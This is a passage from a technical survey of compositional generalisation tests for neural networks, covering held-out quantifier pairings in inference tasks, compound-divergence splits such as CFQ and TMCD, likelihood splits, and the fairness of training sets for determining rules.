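| at least three | train: yes | test: yes | test: no |
| no | train: no | test: no | test: yes |
| few | train: no | test: no | test: yes |

The full grid has 56 cells. One row and one column cover 14 of them, and in the test the model has to fill in the other 42 from those 14.

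A model can solve an unseen pairing by combining three facts from training. Suppose the test problem is whether "No dogs ran" entails "No small dogs ran". In training, "Some animals ran" doesn't entail "Some dogs ran", and "Some dogs ran" doesn't entail "Some small dogs ran", so adding an adjective has the same effect as choosing a more specific noun. "No animals ran" does entail "No dogs ran" in training, so adding an adjective after "no" should give an entailment too.

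### Easier training sets and a check on the labels

Yanaka and colleagues then made the task easier in stages. At each stage they took one upward and one downward quantifier and added all of their replacements to the training data:

$$S_{i+1} = S_i \cup D_1^{\{q_i^{\uparrow},\,q_i^{\downarrow}\},R}$$

After the first addition, the training set contains three full rows and one column, or 26 of the 56 cells. The test set shrinks to the five quantifiers that still have missing cells. Adding data in stages lets researchers measure how much evidence a model needs, which they can't do with a single split.

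The order in which the pairs were added could affect the results, because some quantifiers are similar. Learning "less than three" helps with "at most three", for instance, while "few" and "a few" differ by one word but support inferences in opposite directions. Yanaka and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the pairs in different orders and averaged the accuracies.

To check the labels, they translated every problem into a logical formula and ran Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, to see whether the hypothesis followed from the premise. Its results matched the computed labels every time. This rules out slips in the program, but it can't settle what vague words mean. For example, the formula for "few" builds in the assumption that "few" is downward. If "few" means a small proportion, that assumption is wrong for the noun, because few dogs may have run even though all the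 small ones did.

### Results on unseen pairings

Yanaka and colleagues compared BERT with an LSTM, which is a recurrent network, and a TreeLSTM, which combines words along the sentence's grammatical structure. Neither had comparable pretraining. On the minimal training set, BERT got about 75% of the unseen pairings right, while the other two stayed near chance. Adding one pair of quantifiers to the training set raised BERT's accuracy to 100%. The LSTM and TreeLSTM improved as the training set grew but never reached 100%.

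One pair probably helped so much because it removed a shortcut. If "some" is the only quantifier that appears with adjectives in training, deleting an adjective always gives an entailment. A model can learn that regularity, ignore the quantifier, and make errors on "no" and "few". Once a downward quantifier also appears with adjectives, deleting an adjective gives an entailment in some training examples and a non-entailment in others.

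However, accuracy fell sharply for every model when Yanaka and colleagues began both sentences with an adverb, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", or a phrase such as "Near the shore". These additions don't affect the answer, and their words had appeared in other positions in the training sentences.

*Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (2022) repeated the minimal split and gives exact figures:

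| Model | Unseen pairings | With an adverb in front | With a prepositional phrase in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.2% | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| BERT, given monotonicity directions | 65.4% | 51.4% | 52.7% |
| GPT-2 | 25.6% | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Natural-logic model | 95.1% | 61.0% | 61.5% |

The natural-logic model works out how each phrase of the hypothesis relates to the premise and combines these relations by fixed rules. A parser supplies the direction of each quantifier, so the model's 95.1% score isn't evidence that it learned the directions. But BERT did not improve when given the same information, so the built-in rules for combining relations probably account for much of the difference. Even with those rules, the model scored 34 points lower when sentences opened with an adverb. GPT-2 scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have learned something in training that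 led it to wrong answers on the new pairings.

Yanaka and colleagues concluded that the models tended to base their judgments on the beginning of the sentence. Later work also found sensitivity to position. In the invented languages of Willkomm and colleagues, some rules had an operator between two single-word arguments, an arrangement the network had seen in training. Five versions of the network answered 86–96% of new queries correctly with these rules, but 8–19% when the operator came before both arguments.

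### Embedded quantifiers and unseen depths

Monotonicity also applies inside embedded clauses, where the directions of the quantifiers combine. For example, "Few lions that hurt at most three small dogs walked" entails "Few lions that hurt at most three dogs walked". "Few" and "at most three" are both downward monotone, so their reversals cancel, and replacing "small dogs" with the more general "dogs" preserves truth.

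To test embedded quantifiers, Yanaka and colleagues trained the models on all the simple sentences and on embedded sentences with some of the quantifiers. They then tested the models on embedded sentences with the remaining quantifiers. BERT did slightly better than chance, and the other two models did no better than chance. Adding more pairs of quantifiers, which had let BERT solve the simple task, didn't help any of the models here.

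They also held out whole depths. A sentence of depth 1 has no embedded clause, and each further level adds one. These are BERT's mean accuracies over five runs:

| Depths in training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 44.1% | 47.6% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| 1–2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 75.2% | 55.0% | 49.9% |
| 1–3 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.9% | 53.5% |
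| 1–4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 89.1% |
| 3 only | 49.6% | 49.8% | 100.0% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| 5 only | 49.9% | 49.1% | 50.6% | 50.9% | 100.0% |

BERT could often handle examples one level deeper than those it had trained on, and it improved when it trained on more depths. It was close to guessing on examples two levels deeper. Its results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points at depth 3 after training on depths 1 and 2. The TreeLSTM did better in that setting, at 86.4% with a standard deviation of 4.1, presumably because it receives the structure of each sentence as part of its input. But its accuracy also fell at depth 4, to 58.6%.

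The last two rows are the most surprising. A model that had learned to handle sentences with four embedded clauses failed on sentences like "Some dogs ran". Someone who understood the long sentences by understanding their parts would find the short ones trivial. Length changes along with structure, though. Depth-1 sentences average 4.6 words and depth-4 sentences 16.6, and a model trained only on long inputs may fail on short ones for that reason alone. Either way, perfect accuracy at one depth didn't show that the model had learned a rule that worked at any other depth.

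These results come from 2020 models, and current models handle at least one related task well. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA". The claim is true if both sentences are affirmative or both negative, and false otherwise, so the signs multiply as they do for monotonicity. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was almost perfect on all four pairings of signs, and it scored 98.9% when two irrelevant assumptions accompanied the relevant one. However, four of the seven open models tested stayed below 60% when the assumption and the claim described different events and the right answer was "unknown". Doan and colleagues tested only negation and held nothing out of training, so their results don't show how Qwen learned to do the task.

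### Which cells to leave out

The row-and-column design depends on which row the evaluator picks. Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021), in *SyGNS*, used the same design with quantifiers and modifiers, and asked models to translate sentences into logical formulas. A model might see "One small tiger ran" and "Two tigers ran" in training and meet "Two small tigers ran" in the test. The table gives a transformer's accuracy on unseen combinations:

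| Quantifier seen with all modifiers | Test on "one", "a" | Test on "two", "three" | Test on "all", "every" |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 99.9% | 18.1% | 8.3% |
| two | 34.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| every | 2.1% | 0.1% | 100.0% |

The transformer generalised almost perfectly within a type of quantifier but badly across types. With "every" as the fixed quantifier, switching to a notation without variables or brackets raised accuracy on "two" and "three" from 0.1% to 99.7%. An evaluator who tries only one fixed quantifier and one output format could therefore conclude that the model generalises almost perfectly or hardly at all, depending on which they chose.

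At the other extreme, an evaluator can remove a single cell, so that the training data illustrate the rule about as fully as possible and a failure is harder to blame on missing evidence. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers to identify pairs of operations on whole numbers and apply them. Each model was trained on 48 of the 49 possible pairs. On the four held-out pairs that he analysed closely, average accuracy ranged from 28% to 73%, while copying from the nearest training examples scored zero. Accuracy fell to between 6% and 33% when the models didn't write out the intermediate steps. The models had evidently learned something beyond the examples, but they applied it unreliably even with only one pair missing.

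A harsher test leaves out a whole row, so that one value of a feature never appears in some role during training. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) splits negated sentences by the word that changes. Training includes "person", "instrument" and "food", among others, while "dog", "building" and "ball" appear only in the test. To get the "dog" problems right, a model must have learned elsewhere which words are more general or more specific than "dog". Success would suggest that the model applies negation to any word it knows, but a failure could be due to the word or to the negation. SCAN's "jump" split is almost the same kind of test, since training includes only one cell of the "jump" row.

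Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, compared missing positions with missing pairs. Their models applied several functions to a string in sequence. The evaluator could keep a function out of the first position or keep two functions from ever being adjacent. Accuracy fell steadily as the positions in training and test grew less alike. When the functions were simple one-to-one letter substitutions, changing which functions were adjacent reduced accuracy much less, unless some pairs were missing altogether. Splits that hold out the same number of combinations can therefore differ greatly in difficulty. Evaluators can also have an algorithm choose the combinations.

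### Seven missing patterns in propositional logic

The most informative comparison comes from Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*. Their models read a logical formula and write out values for its variables that make it true. For "not *a*, and either *b* or *c*", one correct answer is that *a* is false and *b* is true. A formula has the shape of a tree, with each operator as the parent of the parts it applies to, so the natural thing to hold out is a parent–child pair. Langedijk and colleagues made seven training sets, each without one such pattern:

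| Missing pattern | Example | Share of original formulas | How they removed it | Effect on the transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT applied to AND | ¬(*a* ∧ *b*) | 41% | rewrote as ¬*a* ∨ ¬*b* | large drop |
| NOT applied to OR | ¬(*a* ∨ *b*) | 41% | rewrote as ¬*a* ∧ ¬*b* | large drop |
| NOT applied to XOR ("one but not both") | ¬(*a* ⊕ *b*) | 25% | rewrote as *a* ↔ *b* | large drop |
| NOT applied to the variable *b* | ¬*b* | 47% | deleted the formulas | little or none |
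| AND with a negated left part | ¬*a* ∧ *b* | 52% | reordered or rewrote | little or none |
| AND applied to XOR | *a* ∧ (*b* ⊕ *c*) | 26% | deleted the formulas | little or none |
| IFF ("if and only if") applied to NOT | *a* ↔ ¬*b* | 49% | deleted the formulas | little or none |

The rewritten formulas have the same correct answers as the originals, so the training set keeps its size and outputs, and only the form of the input changes.

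Langedijk and colleagues trained four models: an LSTM, a graph network that passes information along the tree, and two transformers, one of which received each symbol's place in the tree. When trained on all patterns, the models found a correct answer for 87–94% of new formulas. Random formulas are often easy to satisfy by luck, so the main test used 8,301 short formulas made from templates. Random guessing scores 26% on this test, while the models trained on all patterns scored at least 97.5%.

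The transformers had trouble only with negated operators. A model trained with NOT applied to the four variables other than *b* could still handle ¬*b*, but a model trained with NOT applied to AND, XOR and IFF failed when NOT was applied to OR. In both cases, training left out only one pairing with NOT, so the number of missing pairings can't explain the difference.

Two simpler explanations, smaller training sets and unfamiliar sequences of symbols, don't account for the failures either. The training sets that led to failure had kept their full size, while the transformers coped well with sets that had lost a quarter to a half of their formulas. The transformers also handled an unfamiliar sequence without much trouble. The formulas put each operator before its parts, so removing negated left parts meant that AND never came directly before NOT in training.

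The wrong answers suggest that the models often ignored the negation. The standard transformer, trained on formulas that never applied NOT to AND, answered ¬(*e* ∧ *b*) by making both variables true, which is the solution to *e* ∧ *b*. Langedijk and colleagues tested for this by deleting the NOT from each test formula and comparing each model's answers with and without it. The standard transformer was the most likely of the four models to give the same answer both times.

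Information about the tree helped the second transformer with negated AND and XOR, though it still did much worse on them than on the other patterns. The LSTM did best on negated XOR. The graph network had a different weakness, scoring 76% on formulas that contained AND applied to XOR. When trained without negated OR, none of the four models could solve even ¬(*a* ∨ *b*). An average over all seven patterns would have hidden most of these differences.

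Pruthi and colleagues argue that a combination should count as unseen only if it computes something new, because different sequences of functions can compute the same thing. In one of their experiments, models that wrote only the final answer scored near zero when no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence, and about 80% when all of them were. By that standard, ¬(*a* ∨ *b*) isn't new, since it is equivalent to ¬*a* ∧ ¬*b*, which the transformers had seen in training. They still failed on it, so they had not learned the link between the two forms.

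## Choosing the split by measured divergence

An evaluator can choose missing cells by hand in a grid of 56, but would struggle to do so in a dataset built from hundreds of rules. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm that searches for a split in which the parts of the problems, called atoms, are about equally frequent in training and test, while their combinations, called compounds, differ in frequency as much as possible.

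Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Both sets contain the same verbs, names and question forms, but combine them differently. In a generated dataset, the atoms are the rules that produced a problem, and a compound is a group of linked rules. If a small compound always occurs inside the same larger one, counting both would count the same thing twice. Keysers and colleagues therefore weight the compounds, and give a small compound like this a weight of zero.

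### The Chernoff coefficient

Let *p*<sub>k</sub> be the share of item *k* in the training set and *q*<sub>k</sub> its share in the test set. The Chernoff coefficient measures how much the two distributions overlap, and the divergence is what remains:

$$C_\alpha(P\|Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}, \qquad D = 1 - C_\alpha(P\|Q)$$

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no item in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

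If four items have training shares *P* = (.4, .4, .1, .1) and test shares *Q* = (.1, .1, .4, .4), then at α = 0.5 each term is √(.4 × .1) = .2, so the coefficient is .8 and the divergence is 0.20. At α = 0.1, the first two terms are about .115 each and the last two about .348. All four add up to .926, which gives a divergence of only about 0.07.

Now remove the last two items from training, so that *P* = (.5, .5, 0, 0). The divergence rises to 0.55 at α = 0.5, but to 0.77 at α = 0.1. The lower setting hardly reacts when an item becomes four times rarer in training than in the test, and reacts strongly when the item disappears. Rewriting each term shows why:

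$$p^{0.1} q^{0.9} = q\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{0.1}$$

The factor (*p*/*q*)<sup>0.1</sup> is .79 for a compound ten times rarer in training than in the test, .50 for one a thousand times rarer, and zero for one that never occurs in training. The divergence is therefore close to the share of the test's compounds that are missing from training, which is 80% in this example. This suits a test of new combinations, where a single occurrence of a compound in training can matter more than its exact frequency. For atoms, the aim is equal familiarity, so α = 0.5 is a better fit because it is more sensitive to moderate differences in frequency.

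Keysers and colleagues allow an atom divergence of at most 0.02. With two atoms, that is roughly the difference between a 50:50 mix in training and a 70:30 mix in the test. They also require every atom in the test to occur in training. Without this requirement, atoms that make up almost 4% of the test could be missing from training and the split would still meet the limit.

### The search and the CFQ dataset

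The search starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples one at a time. At each step it picks the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets, and it occasionally removes an example to avoid getting stuck. Some of its choices are random, so it can produce many different splits with the same target. An evaluator can raise the target in steps of 0.1 to get a series of increasingly novel splits.

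Keysers and colleagues built the Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) dataset for this method. Its 239,357 English questions come from 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN. One question is "Which costume designer of [E.T.] married [Mannequin]'s cinematographer?" The model has to translate each question into SPARQL, a language for querying databases such as Freebase, which is a large collection of facts. Placeholders replace the names, so the model doesn't have to learn them. Each split has about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions.

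Measuring older kinds of split on the same scale gave some surprising values:

| Split of CFQ | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unseen question patterns | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Unseen query patterns | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Longer questions | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Longer queries | 0.033 | 0.176 |
| Maximum compound divergence (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.694–0.713 |

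A query pattern is a query with its names and properties blanked out. Every pattern in the fourth-lowest row of values is new to the model, but the compounds are distributed almost as they would be in a random split.

Keysers and colleagues trained a recurrent network and two kinds of transformer from scratch. All three got 97–99% of the CFQ questions right on a random split and 15–19% on the maximum-divergence splits. On SCAN, their accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 1% and 6% when the data was split by the same method. Across splits of varying divergence, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy on CFQ, and differences in length for 11–22%. Length still plays some part, since the training queries in the maximum-divergence splits are on average only 73–84% as long as the test queries.

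### Later scores on CFQ

Later models have surpassed those scores. In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) tested a network designed for SCAN and another designed to learn algorithms, and neither did significantly better than the general-purpose ones. Pretraining helped more, bringing the model T5 close to perfect on SCAN's "jump" split, but not on CFQ. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining places similar words close together in a model's internal representations, which makes it easy to substitute one word for another. That would be enough for "jump", but CFQ's new compounds often involve larger structures.

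Combining pretraining with a simpler output notation raised the best average accuracy on CFQ to 42.1%. In SPARQL, "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" takes four clauses, one for each pairing of a director with a film. The simpler notation groups the names, as in "{M0, M1} directed {M2, M3}", and a program then restores the full query.

Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, reached 95.0%. The table sets their result beside earlier ones that they list and the 2026 results of Fu and Liu:

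| System | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, fine-tuned | 58.5% | 27.0% | 18.4% | 34.6% |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 65.0% | 41.0% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| T5-3B, with a simpler output notation | 88.4% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| LeAR, an architecture that learns a grammar | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Codex, prompted to decompose the question | 94.3% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
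| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 91.0% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after reinforcement learning | 92.1% | 76.2% | 83.4% | 83.9% |

About two-thirds of T5-3B's errors disappeared when the output notation changed while the questions and split stayed the same. Much of the original difficulty evidently came from writing SPARQL.

Drozdov and colleagues prompted Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, without fine-tuning it. They had it parse each question into a tree, chose 4 to 35 worked examples that matched parts of the tree, and had it translate simpler questions before the full one. The examples came from a pool of 1,000, about 1% of the training set. On a sample of 500 questions from the first split, this method got 94.4% right, compared with 87.2% for chain of thought and 80.8% for plain examples. As with SCAN, people designed the decomposition, so the 95.0% doesn't show that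 Codex would have found it alone. But even with plain examples, Codex scored far above the 2019 results.

Reinforcement learning seems to have improved Llama's first answer more than it expanded the range of correct answers Llama could find. On the third split, with sampled answers, the fine-tuned model was right 77.9% of the time with one try and 83.3% with ten. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 83.4% and 83.6%. Fu and Liu also found that the fine-tuned model's wrong queries contained more of the three-token sequences that were common in training, which suggests that it often relied on familiar fragments.

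### Questions that people wrote

The method requires a record of which rules produced each problem, and questions written by people have no such record. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, avoided this requirement by using only the output. A database query has a formal structure even when the question is in ordinary English, so "longest" and "river" can be atoms and "longest(river)" a compound. They call the result a target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) split, where "target" means the output.

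They also replaced the limit on atom divergence with the weaker condition that every atom in the test set occurs at least once in the training set. Their search starts with a random split and swaps examples until the condition holds. It then keeps swapping pairs of examples between the two sets as long as a swap raises the compound divergence.

Shaw and colleagues applied this to GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, and to Spider, a larger set of questions about many databases:

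| Dataset and split | Compound divergence | Test problems with an unseen atom | T5-base accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, random | 0.03 | 1.4% | 91.1% |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 0.17 | 4.3% | 39.1% |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 0.19 | 0% | 54.3% |
| Spider, random | 0.03 | 6.2% | 82.0% |
| Spider, unseen query templates | 0.08 | 30.3% | 59.2% |
| Spider, longer questions | 0.08 | 27.4% | 49.0% |
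| Spider, TMCD | 0.18 | 0% | 60.9% |

The TMCD splits are hard, but the length splits are harder even though their compound divergence is lower. This is because T5 rarely wrote outputs much longer than those in its training data, a kind of failure that compound divergence can't predict.

The weaker condition on atoms also makes errors harder to interpret. In 53% of T5-base's errors on the GeoQuery TMCD split, the correct query contained an atom that occurred in only one training example. Some of these errors may be due to the rare atom rather than to a new combination of well-known atoms. A cap on atom divergence is meant to prevent this.

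GeoQuery's TMCD splits remained difficult for GPT-3.5. In *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a system to select worked examples that together cover the structure of the required query. With these examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 78.2% on a random split and 51.5%, 44.2% and 59.1% on three TMCD splits. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so these figures are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

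### Putting rare sentences in the test

Ordinary NLI problems have no generating rules or formal outputs, so neither form of the method applies to them directly. *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (Godbole and Jia, 2022) instead uses the probability GPT-2 assigns to each sentence to measure how unusual it is, and puts the least probable sentences in the test set.

For SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, GPT-2 scores how probable each hypothesis is given the premise and the label. In one version, Godbole and Jia first fine-tune GPT-2 on SNLI, dividing the dataset into three parts so that the model never scores sentences it was trained on. They split each label separately to keep the labels balanced. Because long sentences are less probable, they also make versions that select the least probable sentences of each length.

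ELECTRA-large, a pretrained encoder, scored 91.0% on random splits of SNLI and 81.6% on the fine-tuned version with length controlled. Human accuracy, estimated from problems that several people had labelled, fell from 88.7% to 84.4%. So nearly half of the model's drop could come from problems that are ambiguous, mislabelled or hard for anyone.

When Godbole and Jia reversed the split, training on rare sentences and testing on common ones, ELECTRA-large scored 97.4%. They concluded that the difficulty is specifically in generalising to rare sentences. The reversal shows that a shift of this size does not always lower scores, but rare sentences might be harder whatever a model has trained on. Training a model on a random sample and testing it on the same rare sentences would help to separate the two explanations.

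Spider rates its queries by difficulty, so Godbole and Jia could estimate how much harder queries contributed to the drop in scores. T5-base scored 80.6% on development problems from a random split and 64.8% on those from a likelihood split. The likelihood split had a larger share of hard queries, but that alone would have lowered the score only to about 77%. Most of the drop must have another source, though Godbole and Jia acknowledge that they can't fully explain it. A likelihood split is easy to make for almost any dataset, but it isn't a clean test of held-out combinations, because the rare sentences also have more unusual words and more complex grammar along with more new compounds.

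### How far the numbers are comparable

*Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that hand-made splits are hard to compare across datasets because each defines a new combination differently. Compound divergence puts them on one scale, which has proved informative within a single dataset. But even within one dataset, splits with nearly equal divergence can differ greatly in difficulty. The three maximum-divergence splits of CFQ differ by less than 0.02 in divergence, yet T5-base scored 58.5% on one and 18.4% on another, so results from only one such split could be badly misleading.

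Across datasets, the values depend on what the evaluator calls a compound:

- In *Subword Segmental Machine Translation* (2023), words are the compounds, and the atoms are morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words.
- *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (2023) uses grammatical relations between words, and its most extreme splits reach a compound divergence of exactly 1.
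- *Improving Compositional Generalization in Math Word Problem Solving* (2022) had to sort the quantities into clusters before it could measure anything, because a bare number has too little meaning to serve as an atom.

A divergence of 0.7 therefore may not represent the same degree of novelty in two datasets. In the machine translation study, divergence also varied with set size, and even random splits had lower divergences when the training and test sets were closer in size.

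The method also doesn't divide problems simply into seen and unseen, because a CFQ question contains many compounds, and some may be new while others are familiar. Researchers usually compare accuracy on a maximum-divergence split with accuracy on a random split. This compares two models trained on different data, whereas the generalisation gap defined earlier compares the same model's accuracy on two groups of problems.

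A low score doesn't show which rule the model failed on, either. In a hand-chosen grid, the evaluator can see that a model fails when "no" is combined with an adjective. CFQ has 443 rules and compounds of many sizes, so someone has to read the errors. When Keysers and colleagues did so for the first CFQ split, they found that the models' most common error was leaving out part of the query. Asked which film producer's spouse had both edited and executive produced three films, the best model left out "executive produced". The divergence score could not have predicted that omission, or distinguished a failure to handle the conjunction from a tendency to write queries that are too short.

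## Whether the training data determine the rule

A wrong answer on a new combination is evidence against a model only if the training data determine the right answer. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that otherwise nobody can tell a limit of the model from a gap in the data that would make any model fail. They propose giving the same training data to a very simple learner that does little more than memorise. If the simple learner solves the whole test, the split is fair, and a neural network's failure must be caused by something other than a gap in the data.

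### A learner that stores each step

People solve many problems in steps that form a tree. To evaluate (2 + 3) × 4, we add 2 and 3 and multiply the result by 4. The multiplication needs only the value 5 and not the numbers that produced it. A composition tree describes a procedure of this kind. Its leaves are the pieces of the input. Every other node *a* has a function that takes the values of the nodes directly below it, *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>m</sub>, and produces a new value:

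$$Func(a): Dom(c_1) \times \dots \times Dom(c_m) \to Dom(a)$$

where *Dom* is the set of values a node can have. The value at the top of the tree is the answer.

The simple learner receives the tree and training examples that give the correct value at every node. For each node, it records the function's inputs and outputs in a table. At test time it works up the tree and looks up each value, so it fails only when a table lacks an entry. A training set is therefore fair if it includes every input that each function could receive.

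This learner can solve new problems because it has a separate table for each node. If it has seen (2 + 3) × 4, and has seen 1 + 4 in another problem, it can also evaluate (1 + 4) × 4, since both sums are 5. Fairness guarantees only that a test can be solved. A split that put every test problem in the training data would also be fair, so an evaluator still has to make the split hard.

### Four sentences that settle eight

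The smallest example in the 2019 work has eight logical sentences, such as "T ⇒ ¬F", where T means true and F means false. The sign ¬ reverses the value after it, and ε leaves it unchanged. The arrow means "if … then", so the sentence is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false.

| Training sentence | Right side | Whole sentence | Test sentence | Right side | Whole sentence |
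|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | F | F | T ⇒ εT | T | T |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T | T | T ⇒ ¬T | F | F |
| F ⇒ εT | T | T | F ⇒ εF | F | T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F | T | F ⇒ ¬F | T | T |

The two letters always differ in training and always match in the test, so every test sentence contains a held-out combination. But the four training sentences cover every entry in the operators' tables, because ¬ and ε each appear with both T and F, and the arrow appears with all four pairs of values. The learner can evaluate the test sentence T ⇒ ¬T by looking up ¬T, which is F, and then T ⇒ F, which is also F.

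All four sentences are necessary. Without F ⇒ ¬T, for instance, the table for ¬ has no entry for T, and the table for ⇒ has no entry for the case where both sides are false.

The values in the "right side" column are also needed to determine the answer, even with the same sentences and the same tree. A learner that saw only the value of each whole training sentence could assume that ¬ always produces T. This assumption fits all four training sentences, but it wrongly makes T ⇒ ¬T true.

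### Two tests with missing entries

In *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?*, Bowman trained a small network on pairs of short sentences, labelled with one of seven logical relations. Two of his tests hold out entire patterns:

- SUBCLASS-OUT removes one pattern of reasoning, such as every pair like "most dogs bark" and "no dogs bark", where only the quantifier changes.
- PAIR-OUT removes every example with "most" on one side and "no" on the other, including those in which the nouns or verbs also differ.

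Geiger and colleagues judge both tests unfair. In their composition tree, each pair of quantifiers has its own table, which maps the relation between the phrases that the quantifiers apply to onto the relation between the resulting phrases. SUBCLASS-OUT deletes an entry from the table for "most" and "no", and PAIR-OUT deletes the whole table. Geiger and colleagues make the same objection to a 2018 test by Veldhoen and Zuidema, which held out every equivalence like the one between "all dogs bark" and "no dogs don't bark".

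However, Bowman's network solved some problems that the storing learner could not. On "most dogs bark" and "no dogs bark", with various nouns in place of "dogs", it was right 100% of the time in SUBCLASS-OUT and 93.6% in PAIR-OUT. A learner that can chain relations could work out that these two sentences can't both be true, because "most dogs bark" entails "some dogs bark", which is the negation of "no dogs bark". The network's success is weak evidence that it did anything like this, because it got only 36.8% of all the held-out problems right in the same SUBCLASS-OUT experiment.

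The network scored 0% on "some" and "no" in both tests. Bowman argues that the remaining examples support only a weaker relation, that the two sentences can't both be true, and don't establish that one of them must be. The network gave this weaker answer every time in SUBCLASS-OUT and 84% of the time in PAIR-OUT. If Bowman is right, this was the best available answer, and the split explains the score of zero.

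### A fair test that most networks failed

Geiger and colleagues built an NLI dataset to show that a fair test can also be hard. Each sentence has two quantifiers and can include adjectives, adverbs and negation. For example, "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "No tall kid does not kick some large rock". There are more than 10<sup>26</sup> possible problems. Different nouns, verbs and modifiers count as unrelated, so the only word meanings a model needs are those of the quantifiers and the negation.

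They constructed the smallest kind of training set that is still fair, drew 500,000 examples from it, and confirmed that the storing learner solved the test perfectly. The neural networks also received labels for the intermediate steps. For each problem they had to predict 12 relations, including those between matching phrases such as "happily kicks" and "kicks". The table gives mean accuracy over five runs:

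| Network | How it processes the sentences | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | averages the words of each sentence | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| TreeNN | follows the grammar of each sentence separately | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| LSTM encoder | reads each sentence word by word | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| Attention LSTM | reads word by word and links words across the sentences | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| CompTreeNN | combines both sentences along the composition tree | 99.7% | 80.2% |
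| CompTreeNTN | same, with a more powerful combining function | 99.9% | 90.3% |

The three labels are equally common, so random guessing would score 33%. In this dataset, the premise and hypothesis together contain an even number of negative words whenever the label is entailment, and an odd number whenever it is contradiction. A rule that used only this count, and never answered "neutral", would score 67%, which is higher than any of the four standard networks scored.

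The LSTM encoder had almost perfect training accuracy, so it clearly failed to generalise. The TreeNN and the attention LSTM didn't fully fit their training data, which makes their test scores harder to interpret.

Geiger and colleagues blame the architecture. Three of the standard networks compress each of the two sentences into a single vector before comparing them, and the attention LSTM can match words across sentences but can't build up the comparison phrase by phrase. Doubling the size of the word vectors changed little. When they added redundant examples to the training set, the two tree networks soon reached perfect accuracy, while the other networks' accuracy stayed low until the task was almost pure memorisation.

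All six networks failed when trained without the intermediate labels. This is expected because the data then don't determine the steps, as with ¬ above.

Later work showed that the network doesn't need a built-in tree. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on the hardest fair version, again with labels for the matching phrases, and it scored 88.5%. A bidirectional LSTM without pretraining scored 46.3%. BERT differs from the LSTM in both architecture and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference.

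### Fair to which learner?

One objection to the 2019 definition is that no finite set of examples determines a rule by itself, because many rules fit any training set and a learner needs assumptions to choose among them. The storing learner has the tree, which is a strong assumption, but it assumes nothing about the functions inside the tree, so it can't extend any of them to a new input. SCAN's "jump" split is unfair by this learner's standard, because "twice" never applies to JUMP in training. Many people would reply that "walk twice" and "run twice" show well enough what "twice" does.

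*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) shows how much can depend on one assumption. Each problem is an image of four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer: 0 to 3 selects the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training images never have a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, though these digits appear elsewhere. Other digits are missing from the two bottom positions. A standard image network got 99.1% of the training problems right and none of the test problems.

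The researchers then pasted the network's internal state for one digit into its processing of another image, and trained the network to answer as if the digit itself had moved. On the same training images, test accuracy rose to 93.9% when they pasted states between different positions, but was only 0.09% when they always pasted a state into the position it came from. Pasting across positions added the information that a 2 is the same digit in any position, which made the training set sufficient to determine the rule.

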